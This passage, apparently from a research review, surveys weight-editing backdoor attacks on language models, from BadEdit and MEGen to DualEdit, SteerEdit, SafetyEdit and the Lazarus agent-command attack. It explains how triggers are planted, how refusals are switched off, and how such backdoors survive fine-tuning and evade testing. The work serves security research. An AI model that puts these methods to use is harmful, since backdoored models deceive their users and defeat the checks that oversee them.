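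This limit is artificial, because public datasets for these tasks contain thousands of examples. Li and colleagues therefore also gave the rival methods the full training set, which has 67,349 examples for film reviews, and poisoned half of it. All three methods then exceeded 98% ASR on both film reviews and news topics, on both models, so BadEdit's advantage nearly disappeared.

The remaining difference was in side effects. The table shows scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering unrelated to film reviews.

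| Method | Examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | none | 44.5% | 55.6% |
| BadEdit | 15 | 44.3% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 67,349 | 31.6% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first few layers | 67,349 | 37.9% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning with outputs held close | 67,349 | 33.4% | 44.1% |

These losses are large, but they may come more from how Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models than from fine-tuning itself. The amount of data hardly affected the damage to GPT2-XL, whose CoQA score fell by 25% to 29% of its original value whether they trained the whole model on 15 examples, the full set or something in between. In every case, the training text came from a single task, which tends to make a model worse at others. An attacker could mix in general text or train only a small set of added weights, but Li and colleagues tested neither. Their results show that BadEdit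 does less damage than the three fine-tuning methods they tried, but not how it compares with more careful fine-tuning.

BadEdit also used less GPU memory on GPT2-XL, 10.4 gigabytes compared with 60 for training the whole model. The saving might matter to an attacker with a gaming computer, but renting a larger machine for a few hours is cheap.

### Did clean fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Someone who downloads a model will often fine-tune it for their own task, which could erase a backdoor by accident. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the full clean training set for the same task, updating every weight over three passes through the data. On GPT2-XL, the ASR was still 100% for film reviews and 99.91% for news topics. On GPT-J, it fell to 89.34% and 85.13%.

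They also trained the models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The attack success rate for mother tongues stayed above 99.8% on both models. For opinions, it fell from about 96% to 82.5% on GPT2-XL and from about 97% to 84.4% on GPT-J.

The backdoor probably survived because the clean data did not contain the trigger. Each training step changes a matrix's output most for inputs that resemble the training examples. If the trigger's contribution to the key barely overlaps with anything in an ordinary review, training on ordinary reviews will do little to change the response to it. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly for this reason.

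Backdoors installed by fine-tuning did much worse in the same test. On GPT-J, training the whole model gave an ASR of 95.0% for film reviews, which clean fine-tuning reduced to 0%. But the attacker had again used only 15 examples. Li and colleagues did not report what happened to backdoors installed with the full dataset, which might have lasted longer. The test is good evidence that an edited backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning on these two models, but weak evidence that editing makes backdoors more durable than training does. Later studies tested other models and other kinds of further training.

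### MEGen: a trigger that fits the instruction

Most of BadEdit's target outputs were a single word. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to make a triggered model complete the user's task and also add harmful text on a subject the attacker chose. In the version published in 2025, Qiu and colleagues argue that research on yes-or-no tasks leads users to underestimate what a backdoored model could do.

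MEGen places the trigger in the instruction, such as a request to summarise an article, and does not change the article. BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, proposes a word for each gap in the instruction, and MEGen picks the one that least disturbs the grammar and meaning. The resulting trigger looks more natural than a meaningless word. Qiu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. For film reviews, inputs with MEGen's trigger had a perplexity of 36.8, compared with 51.0 for BadEdit's.

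The position of the trigger also makes the key more stable. MEGen treats the trigger and the word or words just before it as one subject, and takes the key at the end of that subject. In its editing examples, the task text comes after the subject. Later text cannot affect earlier positions in these models, so changing the task text does not change the trigger's key. MEGen therefore avoids much of the variation that BadEdit handles with many different keys, and can make the whole edit in one batch. It still uses several task texts when it fits the value, so that the output suits different inputs.

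The drawback is that the attacker has to build each backdoor around a particular instruction. Qiu and colleagues generated 100 versions of the instruction for film reviews and another 100 for news topics, then chose a trigger and installed a backdoor for each. The average ASR was 99.2% for film reviews and 94.5% for news topics. The method can therefore produce backdoors for many different instructions, but these results don't show that one installed backdoor will still work when a user rephrases the request.

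The main tests used the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 5 to 30 editing examples. The edit took between 37 and 243 seconds, depending on the task and the number of examples. The attack success rate was at least 99.8% on film reviews and between 91.6% and 98.0% on news summaries. Without the trigger, the model produced the attacker's content on at most 1.4% of inputs. The model had been through safety training, but the test inputs were harmless tasks, which safety training does not teach a model to refuse.

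More editing examples sometimes made the attack less effective. On factual questions, the attack success rate was about 94% with 5 to 20 examples but fell to 62.8% with 30. On news topics with worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 98.6% with 5 editing examples to 66.7% with 15, then rose to 87.9% with 30. Qiu and colleagues suggest worked examples weaken the trigger by making the context more complex. The uneven pattern also suggests that the results depend heavily on which editing examples the attacker chooses.

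The edit also had side effects. Clean accuracy on news topics with worked examples was 46.5% after an edit with 10 examples and 41.6% after an edit with 15 or more. The largest loss was on another chat model, Baichuan2-7B, where an edit with five examples achieved an ASR of 99.8% on film reviews but cut clean accuracy from 89.9% to 70.8%, a drop that a user might well notice. Qiu and colleagues present the results on this model as a success, which is fair for the ASR but not for the claim that the edit leaves normal behaviour intact.

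Further training on clean film reviews hid this damage. The edited Baichuan2 then had the same accuracy as a clean model given the same training, 96.6%, and its ASR was still 96.3%. On Llama 2, the ASR after similar training was between 91.6% and 98.2% across film reviews and news topics. These tests were milder than Li and colleagues' fine-tuning of the whole model, because they used QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's existing weights, including the edited ones, frozen.

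Qiu and colleagues counted successes in a way that could make the ASR somewhat too high. They first searched each output for keywords, then asked GPT-4 to look for the attacker's content in outputs that had no match, and finally read the remaining failures. The last two steps find successes that the keyword search missed, but nobody checked whether the outputs with a keyword really were successes.

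A natural-looking trigger is also risky for the attacker because a user might type it by chance. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* recommends rare words partly because words with real meanings can cause what it calls "trigger leakage". MEGen tries to reduce accidental activation by linking the backdoor to the combination of the trigger and the word before it. The reported rate of 1.4% or less was measured on inputs without the trigger, so it does not show whether this works. A better test would put the trigger after a different word or replace it with a close synonym.

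### Concept-ROT: a topic as the trigger

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trigger word with a topic. The backdoor activates when a prompt is about, for example, computer science, however the prompt is worded. A safety-trained model then answers harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

Because a topic has no single token at which to take a key, Concept-ROT uses a concept vector, a direction in the space of keys that distinguishes texts about the topic from other texts. An attacker can find this vector by running the model on both kinds of text and comparing the keys. The comparison removes much of what the texts share, such as ordinary grammar, and leaves what is particular to the topic. The clean examples in BadEdit serve a similar purpose, but the comparison in Concept-ROT happens before the edit, when the attacker is choosing the key.

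The attacker then stores the concept vector, $q$, with a rank-one update, as if it were the key for a fact. Similar keys also receive part of the change, which is a nuisance in a fact edit, but the attacker relies on it here. Prompts about computer science produce different keys, but if those keys all have a large component along $q$, they all receive a large share of the change.

The smooth response also makes the boundary of the topic hard to control. Texts about related subjects use similar vocabulary and ideas, so their keys may also have a sizeable component along $q$. Prompts on related subjects are the natural near-miss triggers for a topic backdoor, and they are much harder to exclude than misspellings of a rare-word trigger.

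The attacker can make the backdoor stricter by lengthening $q$, the key in the ROME formula. Doubling its length halves the change for every prompt. The change may then be too small to affect the later layers' behaviour on prompts about related subjects, but it may also be too small on prompts that mention the chosen topic only briefly. Shortening $q$ has the opposite effect. If the keys from the chosen topic and a related subject overlap, no length of $q$ prevents both false triggers and missed ones.

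Users supply a topic trigger themselves, so the attacker cannot control who activates the backdoor or when. Concept-ROT reduces the number of people who would notice by making the topic affect whether the model refuses harmful requests. A student who asks an ordinary question about computer science should still get an ordinary answer, and the model should behave differently only when someone asks a harmful question about the subject.

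### Why exact control weakens as the target gets longer

An attacker can make a model choose one label almost every time. Making it reproduce a particular paragraph is much harder. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an exact text $y_1, \dots, y_m$ after a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Even if the edit makes each token 99% likely, the model will produce a 10-token text without error about 90% of the time, a 50-token text about 61% and a 200-token text about 13%.

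The edit also has less influence on each later token. The attacker stores one value for the trigger, so a single vector has to make every token in the target more likely, which is harder for a longer target. Each new token also depends on the growing text that the model has already generated. If the model departs from the target once, it continues from words that the attacker did not plan for and may return to its usual behavior.

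The results for BadEdit and MEGen fit this account. In BadEdit's opinion task, the attacker edited the model to produce a short opening that expressed dislike, and the model wrote the rest. The ASR was about 96%, a little lower than for the tasks with one-word answers, even though the scorer accepted any relevant negative reply. In one example, GPT2-XL continued with racist hate speech that was not part of the target. MEGen's outputs varied more. Some repeated the attacker's phrase in full, some kept only part of its structure, and others omitted the phrase but covered a related dangerous subject.

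How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A backdoor that must insert a web address or a computer command fails if one character is wrong. If the attacker only wants a hostile tone or a general subject, many texts will work, and a loosely controlled model may be more convincing because its output fits the conversation.

Switching off refusals is harder because the model must keep complying for a whole answer, although the attacker doesn't need exact wording. *DualEdit* reports that editing attacks are often unstable on safety-trained models, which may begin by agreeing to a request and then refuse it. This is called a safety fallback. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) reports that a model may also agree and continue fluently without ever providing what the user asked for. An edit that controls only the first few words can therefore appear to work even when the full answer doesn't fulfill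 the request.

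## Edits that switch off refusals in safety-trained models

A backdoor that switches off refusals has to counteract the model's safety training. The simplest approach uses the method for one-word answers to make the model begin its reply to a triggered request with a word of agreement. The attacker then relies on the model to go on and answer the request, because in ordinary text an answer usually follows a promise to give one.

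These edits work only some of the time because of safety fallback, in which the model starts to comply and then refuses. In examples from *DualEdit*, Llama 2 models edited with ROME and BadEdit agreed to help with a hacking request, then warned that hacking is illegal and gave no instructions.

### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Research on safety training explains why forcing the opening of a reply works. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models and found that they differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a reply. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Those phrases seem to account for much of the model's safety. When Qi and colleagues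 forced the base Llama 2 to begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, without any safety training.

The reason is easier to see if we split the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this close to zero by making the first token $h_1$ very unlikely, while leaving the second factor almost unchanged. Little in training pushes the second factor down as well. People who write training examples don't normally include replies that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

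Qi and colleagues tested this by forcing the safety-trained Llama 2 to start its reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. They trained a second version on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Harmful tokens forced | Standard model | After training on recovery |
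|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The standard model gave almost no harmful replies without forced tokens, so forcing five tokens undid much of its safety training. A small amount of extra training mostly repaired the weakness.

### What the fallback adds to this account

Safety training seems to affect more than the opening of a reply, so forcing the opening is not always enough. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the standard model's replies were not harmful. Some of those may have been poor answers, though the fallback suggests that many were late refusals. *DualEdit* gives more direct evidence. In models edited with earlier methods, the probability of refusal words often rose again between about the 10th and 27th tokens, well after the model had agreed to help.

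An edit that forces a word of agreement also constrains the model less than the forty tokens of a harmful answer that Qi and colleagues used, which commit it to a particular answer. After a word of agreement, the model can still say almost anything, including a polite refusal in the next sentence.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports much less resistance once a harmful reply has begun. After a 25-token harmful opening, the refusal rates of several safety-trained models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. Replies that drifted into something harmless were not counted as refusals.

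Zhang and colleagues also found that the models still had the information they needed to refuse. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, many models started refusing again. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but more than 95% of the time with the marker inserted, even after 500 tokens. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was less accurate at the last ordinary token.

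One plausible reading is that the model continues to represent whether a conversation is harmful, but this representation usually has little effect once a reply is under way. A safety fallback would then be an exception. None of these experiments tests the link between this representation and safety fallbacks in an edited model.

The training method also affects how far into a reply a model continues to suppress harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that trains the model in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful reply, the staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one, averaged over three models. As safety training improves, models altered by editing attacks may therefore return to refusing partway through a reply more often.

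### JailbreakEdit: many ways of agreeing

JailbreakEdit, the method in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, uses ROME's rank-one update but stores a value that makes many compliant ways to open a response more likely, instead of one fixed word. This value is meant to represent something closer to agreement in general, so that the model can use whichever opening fits the request.

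When JailbreakEdit's developers used ROME to force a single word of agreement on Llama-2-7B, that word became the most likely first token, but the next most likely was typical of a refusal. After JailbreakEdit, the eight most likely first tokens were all compliant or neutral.

They tested three models on three sets of harmful requests. A classifier sorted the replies into six kinds, and a reply counted as a success if it directly followed the instruction. The table gives the overall rates.

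| Model | Unedited | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.05% | 10.90% | 62.86% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 21.47% | 19.93% | 76.15% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.52% | 47.53% | 86.78% |

On the individual sets, the ASR was over 61% for every model and reached 90.38% at most. The maximum came from Vicuna, which had complied with 37.90% of the same requests before the edit, so the edit accounts for only part of that figure. Overall, the edit added about 47 percentage points on Vicuna, compared with 53 on Llama 2 and 55 on ChatGLM2. Part of the effect on Vicuna did not depend on the trigger, because the edit also made the model less safe without it, raising the untriggered rate on one set from 33.56% to 49.66%.

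Aiming at more openings seems to have helped JailbreakEdit. On Llama-2-7B, the version with four openings beat adapted versions of ROME and MEMIT on two of the three sets, but on the third it achieved 61.22% to ROME's 66.89%. With 16 openings, JailbreakEdit led on all three sets, with rates between 69% and 75%. The gains levelled off at about 16 openings.

With few openings, the model still sometimes began to comply and then refused. In the one example the developers show in detail, this stopped with eight openings. They link this change to attention, since later tokens attended more to the trigger as the number of openings grew. This fits their explanation, but the increase could also be a side effect of a stronger edit.

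The same tests included a Llama 2 model that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning its training. It scored about 89% on all three sets, well above JailbreakEdit. But more than 99% of its replies were a single sentence, which is rarely enough to answer a harmful request properly, while JailbreakEdit's replies were much longer. The classifier's scores are therefore better evidence that a model stopped refusing than that it gave useful help.

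### DualEdit: making refusal less likely too

JailbreakEdit makes agreement more likely but does not directly make refusal less likely. DualEdit, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, stores a value that raises the probability of compliant words and lowers the probability of words that introduce a refusal.

DualEdit balances the strength of its two aims for each model, because the model may still refuse later if the push towards agreement dominates, or fail to complete the answer if the push against refusal does. It also works with a few representative groups of expressions instead of a long list, because trying to suppress every way of refusing at once can pull the edit in conflicting directions.

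The table compares it with the best of four other methods (BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT and JailbreakEdit) on three sets of harmful requests called DAN, DNA and Misuse. All rates are for prompts with the trigger.

| Model | Requests | Unedited | Best rival | DualEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | DAN | 14.87% | 73.71% (MEMIT) | 81.28% |
| Llama-2-7B | DNA | 4.08% | 67.59% (MEMIT) | 75.32% |
| Llama-2-7B | Misuse | 13.83% | 70.17% (MEMIT) | 81.63% |
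| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 30.92% | 75.43% (JailbreakEdit) | 88.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DNA | 7.69% | 66.21% (JailbreakEdit) | 87.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misuse | 22.33% | 61.33% (MEMIT) | 59.12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 11.51% | 62.29% (JailbreakEdit) | 75.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DNA | 6.93% | 62.07% (MEMIT) | 74.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Misuse | 14.14% | 60.07% (MEMIT) | 65.74% |

DualEdit had the highest attack success rate in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The exception was the Misuse requests with Llama-3.1-8B, where MEMIT reached 61.33% and DualEdit 59.12%. This result contradicts the paper's claim that DualEdit has the highest rate on every model and dataset.

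MEMIT was the best competing method in six of the nine rows. On Llama-2-7B it beat JailbreakEdit on all three sets, whereas JailbreakEdit's developers had found their four-opening version ahead of MEMIT on the same model. Researchers who propose a method rarely tune the methods they compare it with as carefully as their own, which may explain the reversal. The evidence that a range of openings works better than simpler targets is weaker than the JailbreakEdit results suggest.

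Without the trigger, the edited Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20.45% of the DAN requests, down from 33.55% before the edit. The four rival edits had similar effects. The lower rate helps an attacker who wants the model to look safe, but someone with the original model could notice that the edited one responds differently to harmful requests even without the trigger.

DualEdit's developers define the fallback rate as the share of replies that start by agreeing and later contain a refusal or a contrasting phrase. On the DAN requests with Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 28.40% for DualEdit and 38.10% for the next best method.

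These figures almost certainly measure something broader than the definition. The unedited model scored 75.16%, although a safety-trained model seldom starts by agreeing to a harmful request. *SAFETYEDIT* suggests that this is because the detector in DualEdit's released code searches the first four sentences for words of denial, including "not" and "but", and never checks that the reply began with agreement. It would count a plain refusal as a fallback, and also a full answer that contains one of those words. MEMIT's published rates on the same requests were 74.29% for ASR and 51.43% for fallbacks, so at least a quarter of its replies must have counted as both successes and fallbacks.

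The fallback rate is probably best read as a rough measure of refusing or hedging language. DualEdit did not always do better on this measure. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, JailbreakEdit had a lower rate on all three sets.

To test which parts of DualEdit matter, its developers removed the two refinements, first separately and then together. Each cell gives the ASR, with the fallback rate in brackets.

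| Version | DAN | DNA | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.51% (22.67%) | 77.93% (27.64%) | 72.97% (40.22%) |
| Without balancing the two aims | 71.42% (36.32%) | 66.13% (40.39%) | 65.40% (46.48%) |
| Without grouping expressions | 75.28% (29.45%) | 71.78% (31.69%) | 67.93% (43.48%) |
| Without either | 68.39% (41.83%) | 56.40% (52.13%) | 54.92% (56.41%) |

Balancing mattered more than grouping. With neither, DualEdit did about as well as the older methods, so most of its advantage seems to depend on these two steps. The table doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing refusals, because every version still does that. In a separate test, as the developers increased the weight on suppression, the attack success rate rose to a peak of about 80% and then declined, while the fallback rate fell and then rose. This suggests that a moderate amount of suppression helps.

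The results also depended on the choice of trigger. A short, meaningless trigger gave a high attack success rate with little effect on other prompts. An ordinary word with a clear meaning substantially raised the success rate on prompts without the trigger, and a very common function word made the model comply much more often whether or not the attacker had added the trigger.

**What did the edit cost?** The developers ran seven tests of general ability before and after editing.

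| Model | Average before | Average after | Largest loss on one test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.56% | 61.01% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.64% | 79.72% | 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.50% | 81.54% | 7.14 |

The reported average loss across the three models is below 1.48%, but Llama 2's small gain offsets part of the loss on the newer two. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6 points on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 on difficult school science questions. A casual user might not notice losses of this size, but they are large enough to show up in a comparison with the original model.

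### JEST and SteerEdit: an internal state of compliance

JailbreakEdit and DualEdit both require the attacker to choose which expressions to promote or suppress. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition* that such attacks depend heavily on how many phrases the attacker includes, and become less efficient as the number grows. Their method, JEST, models two regions of the network's internal representations, one associated with rejecting requests and the other with accepting them. When the trigger appears, the edit moves the model's representations from the first region to the second.

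Yang and colleagues report that JEST outperforms earlier editing methods across several models and datasets. They also found that the edited models were more vulnerable to direct prompt attacks, in which the attacker tries to get past refusals through wording alone. This may mean that the edit weakens the model's defenses more generally.

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, SteerEdit, based on a compliance direction. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal vector on harmless requests, which it answers, and its average vector on harmful ones, which it refuses. Adding it to the residual stream pushes a model towards compliance. Researchers normally do this with extra code while the model runs, but an attacker who only distributes weights cannot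 count on the victim running that code. SteerEdit instead changes the weights so that MLP layers add the direction when the trigger is present.

Yin and colleagues show why an attacker might prefer this target. In one example, a model edited with JailbreakEdit agreed to a hateful request but then gave advice on preventing the harm. It never refused, so a search for refusal words could miss that the attack had failed. Yin and colleagues therefore define the fallback rate as the share of replies with a compliant opening minus the share that a stricter scorer counts as successes. For triggered requests on Llama-3-8B, this rate was 29.2% with JailbreakEdit, 8.7% with DualEdit and 2.8% with SteerEdit. The measure is crude, since a reply that succeeds without a recognised opening can cancel out one that opens compliantly and then fails, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between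 JailbreakEdit and the other two.

Keeping the direction switched off when the trigger is absent is harder. SteerEdit uses a projection like AlphaEdit's to avoid the directions that untriggered prompts use, including harmful prompts that the model should still refuse. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B without this constraint, and when the researchers instead removed the model's refusal direction for all inputs.

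| Version | ASR with trigger | ASR without trigger | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the constraint | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Refusal direction removed for all inputs | 85.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |

Without the constraint, the edit is hardly a backdoor, because the model complies about as often without the trigger as with it. Adding the constraint lowered the success rate with the trigger by 12 percentage points. On this evidence, finding something inside the model that controls refusal is easier than making it respond only to the trigger.

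### SafetyEdit: a single unit linked to refusal

SafetyEdit, from October 2026, replaces the compliance direction with a much smaller target, a single neuron in an MLP layer. The idea came from *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), in which Kazemi, Chegini and Safi changed the activity of one neuron while a model was running. Across seven models, this produced unsafe replies to 91.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 91.6% when the refusal direction was removed at every layer.

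An attacker who wants a backdoor has to connect such a neuron to a trigger by changing only the weights. The attacker also has to change the neuron's activity at more than one position, because the neuron has a separate value at every token. *SAFETYEDIT* controlled one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at different positions and tested 32 harmful requests. Controlling it at the four tokens between the request and the reply produced unsafe answers 31.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% when it was controlled throughout the prompt.

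SafetyEdit therefore places the trigger before the request and edits some early attention layers so that the trigger passes a signal to later tokens. In some models, this signal changes the target neuron enough by itself. In others, the method also edits the neuron's input so that the neuron responds to the signal. The trigger has to come first because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. In a test with 32 other requests, moving the trigger from the end of the prompt to the start raised the ASR from 9.4% to 65.6%.

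To check that the signal was responsible for the attack's success, the developers removed it while the edited model ran. The attack success rate fell from 91.7% to 8.3% on 48 requests. It stayed above 80% when they removed a random signal of the same size or removed the real signal at the wrong positions.

On 100 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B edited with SafetyEdit gave replies that the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe 89.0% of the time with the trigger and 6.0% without it. The unedited model's rate was about 5%. The best competing method, SteerEdit, reached 73.0% with the trigger, though the ranking of the methods depends on which scorer is used. SafetyEdit had little effect on general ability. Across the four main models, no score on three tests fell by more than 1.5 percentage points.

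### How do models represent refusal?

The focus of these methods moved from a single word to an internal state and then to a single neuron. The evidence supports the claim that a few simple internal changes are each enough to switch refusal off, but not the stronger claim that refusal is stored in one small place that researchers have gradually found.

Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons in each model where intervening on any one was enough to switch off refusals, so none of them can be the only place where refusal is stored. Refusal may depend on a chain of steps that an intervention can break at many points. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact could work at a layer whether or not that layer held the original information.

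SafetyEdit targets a single neuron, but it alters many weights in the attention layers, and the signal it creates also affects other parts of the network. In the models where the signal works without a direct edit to the neuron, the signal could be suppressing refusal partly through another mechanism.

Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. In four Qwen models, Kazemi and colleagues found that the neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests before safety training. They suggest that safety training connects this existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the steps are separate, since their models could represent a reply as harmful and still continue it. If this is right, an edit could disconnect refusal and leave the recognition of harm intact, which would help anyone trying to repair the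 model without losing its refusals.

SteerEdit's direction could represent either the model's judgment that a request is harmless or its decision to comply, because SteerEdit computes the direction by comparing harmless requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused. Either would make the model answer. Telling them apart would require cases where they differ, such as harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

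The results also do not prove that internal targets work better because they are internal. SteerEdit and SafetyEdit differ from DualEdit not only in their targets but also in which weights they change, how they protect untriggered behavior and where they place the trigger. The SafetyEdit paper acknowledges that its comparison with SteerEdit tests complete methods and does not isolate the effect of the target's size. A convincing test would change only the target.

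SafetyEdit's developers rebuilt SteerEdit and found that adding the compliance direction to two Qwen3 models while they ran was very effective at getting past refusals. But when they wrote the same kind of direction into the weights, the models behaved much the same with and without the trigger. Their reconstruction may be at fault, but they suspect that the keys Qwen3 produces for ordinary prompts make it harder to limit an edit's effect to prompts containing the trigger.

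## Single-neuron edits and edits designed by AI systems

The updates that ROME and its successors make have no threshold, so they also affect keys that merely overlap with the intended one. Another family of edits avoids this by overwriting individual neurons. Leaving out some details of current models, a neuron reads the rescaled residual stream $x$ and adds

$$\sigma(w^\top x - b)\,u$$

to it. Here $w$ is the neuron's row of the input matrix, $u$ is its column of the output matrix and $b$ is a threshold. Because $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into roughly zero, the neuron adds almost nothing unless $w^\top x$ is greater than $b$. An attacker can choose a new $w$ that passes the threshold only when the trigger is present, and a new $u$ that produces the behaviour they want. The neuron loses its old function, so the attacker picks one that the model hardly needs. (SafetyEdit, by contrast,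 relies on a neuron's existing role in refusal.)

### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built backdoors out of existing neurons without training on poisoned data. They worked with image classifiers, where the trigger was usually a small pattern in the corner of a picture. They first looked for neurons they could switch off without losing accuracy on about 100 sample images. Of these, they kept the ones that responded most differently to pictures with and without the pattern, and increased the weights feeding into them until the two sets of responses barely overlapped. They then connected these neurons to the label they wanted the trigger to produce.

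Every backdoored model had an attack success rate of at least 96%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The method needed between 50 and 250 images. In one comparison, data poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do as well.

Hong and colleagues also designed their changes to get past known defences. They kept the new weights within the layer's normal range, and made the neurons inactive on ordinary images so that further training would barely alter those neurons. They argue that no automatic tool will detect every backdoor of this kind, just as none detects every malicious routine in a compiled program. They also think that for each backdoored network there is a test that would expose it, but a defender does not know in advance which one.

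These results don't carry over directly to language models. For the deeper image classifiers, Hong and colleagues adjusted the trigger as well as the weights, changing the pattern's pixels until the network responded strongly to it. An attacker cannot adjust a word gradually. An image classifier also gives only one label per picture, while a language model may have to produce a long sequence of tokens.

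### Stealth edits and when they stay selective

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the single-neuron approach to text. A stealth edit makes a model give a chosen response to one exact prompt. A new neuron detects the vector the model produces at the end of that prompt and steers the model to the response. The attacker needs no training data and can often make the edit on a laptop.

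Sutton and colleagues also proved a limit on how often such an edit can activate by accident. The models rescale their vectors to a similar length before each MLP layer, so we can picture the vectors as points on a sphere. The new neuron responds only inside a small cap around the trigger prompt's point. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary prompts falls inside the cap. Two prompts chosen independently then both fall inside it with probability $p^2$. Any two points in the same small cap are close together, so $p^2$ cannot be larger than $q$, the probability that two random prompts are that close. Therefore

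$$p \le \sqrt{q} = 2^{-(1+n)/2}, \qquad n = -1 - \log_2 q$$

Sutton and colleagues call $n$ the intrinsic dimension of the model's vectors. It is higher when random prompts tend to lie further apart, and it is usually much lower than the number of entries in each vector. The edit can be set off by at most about one ordinary prompt in 1,400 if $n$ is 20, and one in 1.5 million if $n$ is 40.

A companion theorem covers an attacker who picks the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to an ordinary prompt. It similarly limits the chance that any fixed test prompt will activate the edit. A tester with a prepared list of prompts is therefore very unlikely to find the backdoor if the possible triggers are spread out enough.

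The first theorem assumes that prompts arrive at random, so it does not cover someone who deliberately types a near-miss trigger. It also gives only an upper limit on accidental activation, so a low intrinsic dimension makes such activation possible but does not prove it will happen. The theorem does not account for the damage from losing the neuron's old function.

In experiments, Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits from each of two sets of factual prompts, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts activated the new neurons. Edits in early layers were less selective because the intrinsic dimension was lower there, which is consistent with the theorem. When the trigger was a misspelled prompt, other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated the edit. The edits slightly changed the models' text for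 other prompts, in later layers mostly because they removed the original neuron.

This selectivity suits an attacker who can type a secret prompt, but a stealth edit of this kind cannot respond to a trigger word regardless of the text around it, because that text changes the vector the neuron detects.

### Lazarus: making an agent issue a command

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it writes, such as computer commands, and shows it the results. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft described Lazarus, an attack that makes an agent issue a command the attacker chose. Lazarus repurposes "dormant" neurons in the last MLP layer. A neuron counts as dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's normal predictions, which is a stricter test than being rarely active.

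To control a long output exactly, Lazarus uses about one neuron per token of the command instead of one stored value for the whole text. Each neuron activates when the trigger has appeared and the model has just written the preceding part of the command, and it makes the next token the most likely one. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can interfere with them.

Zeng and colleagues proved that one neuron per token is enough if the trigger and each stage of the command produce vectors that a neuron can distinguish from ordinary ones. This condition seems plausible, because simple classifiers could separate triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy. But Zeng and colleagues' guarantee of normal behaviour covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker used to build the edit, while Sutton and colleagues' theorem also covers new prompts from the same distribution.

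The main tests used a harmless command that prints a marker. The table shows the results for a trigger that appears while the agent is working, for example in a file it reads.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
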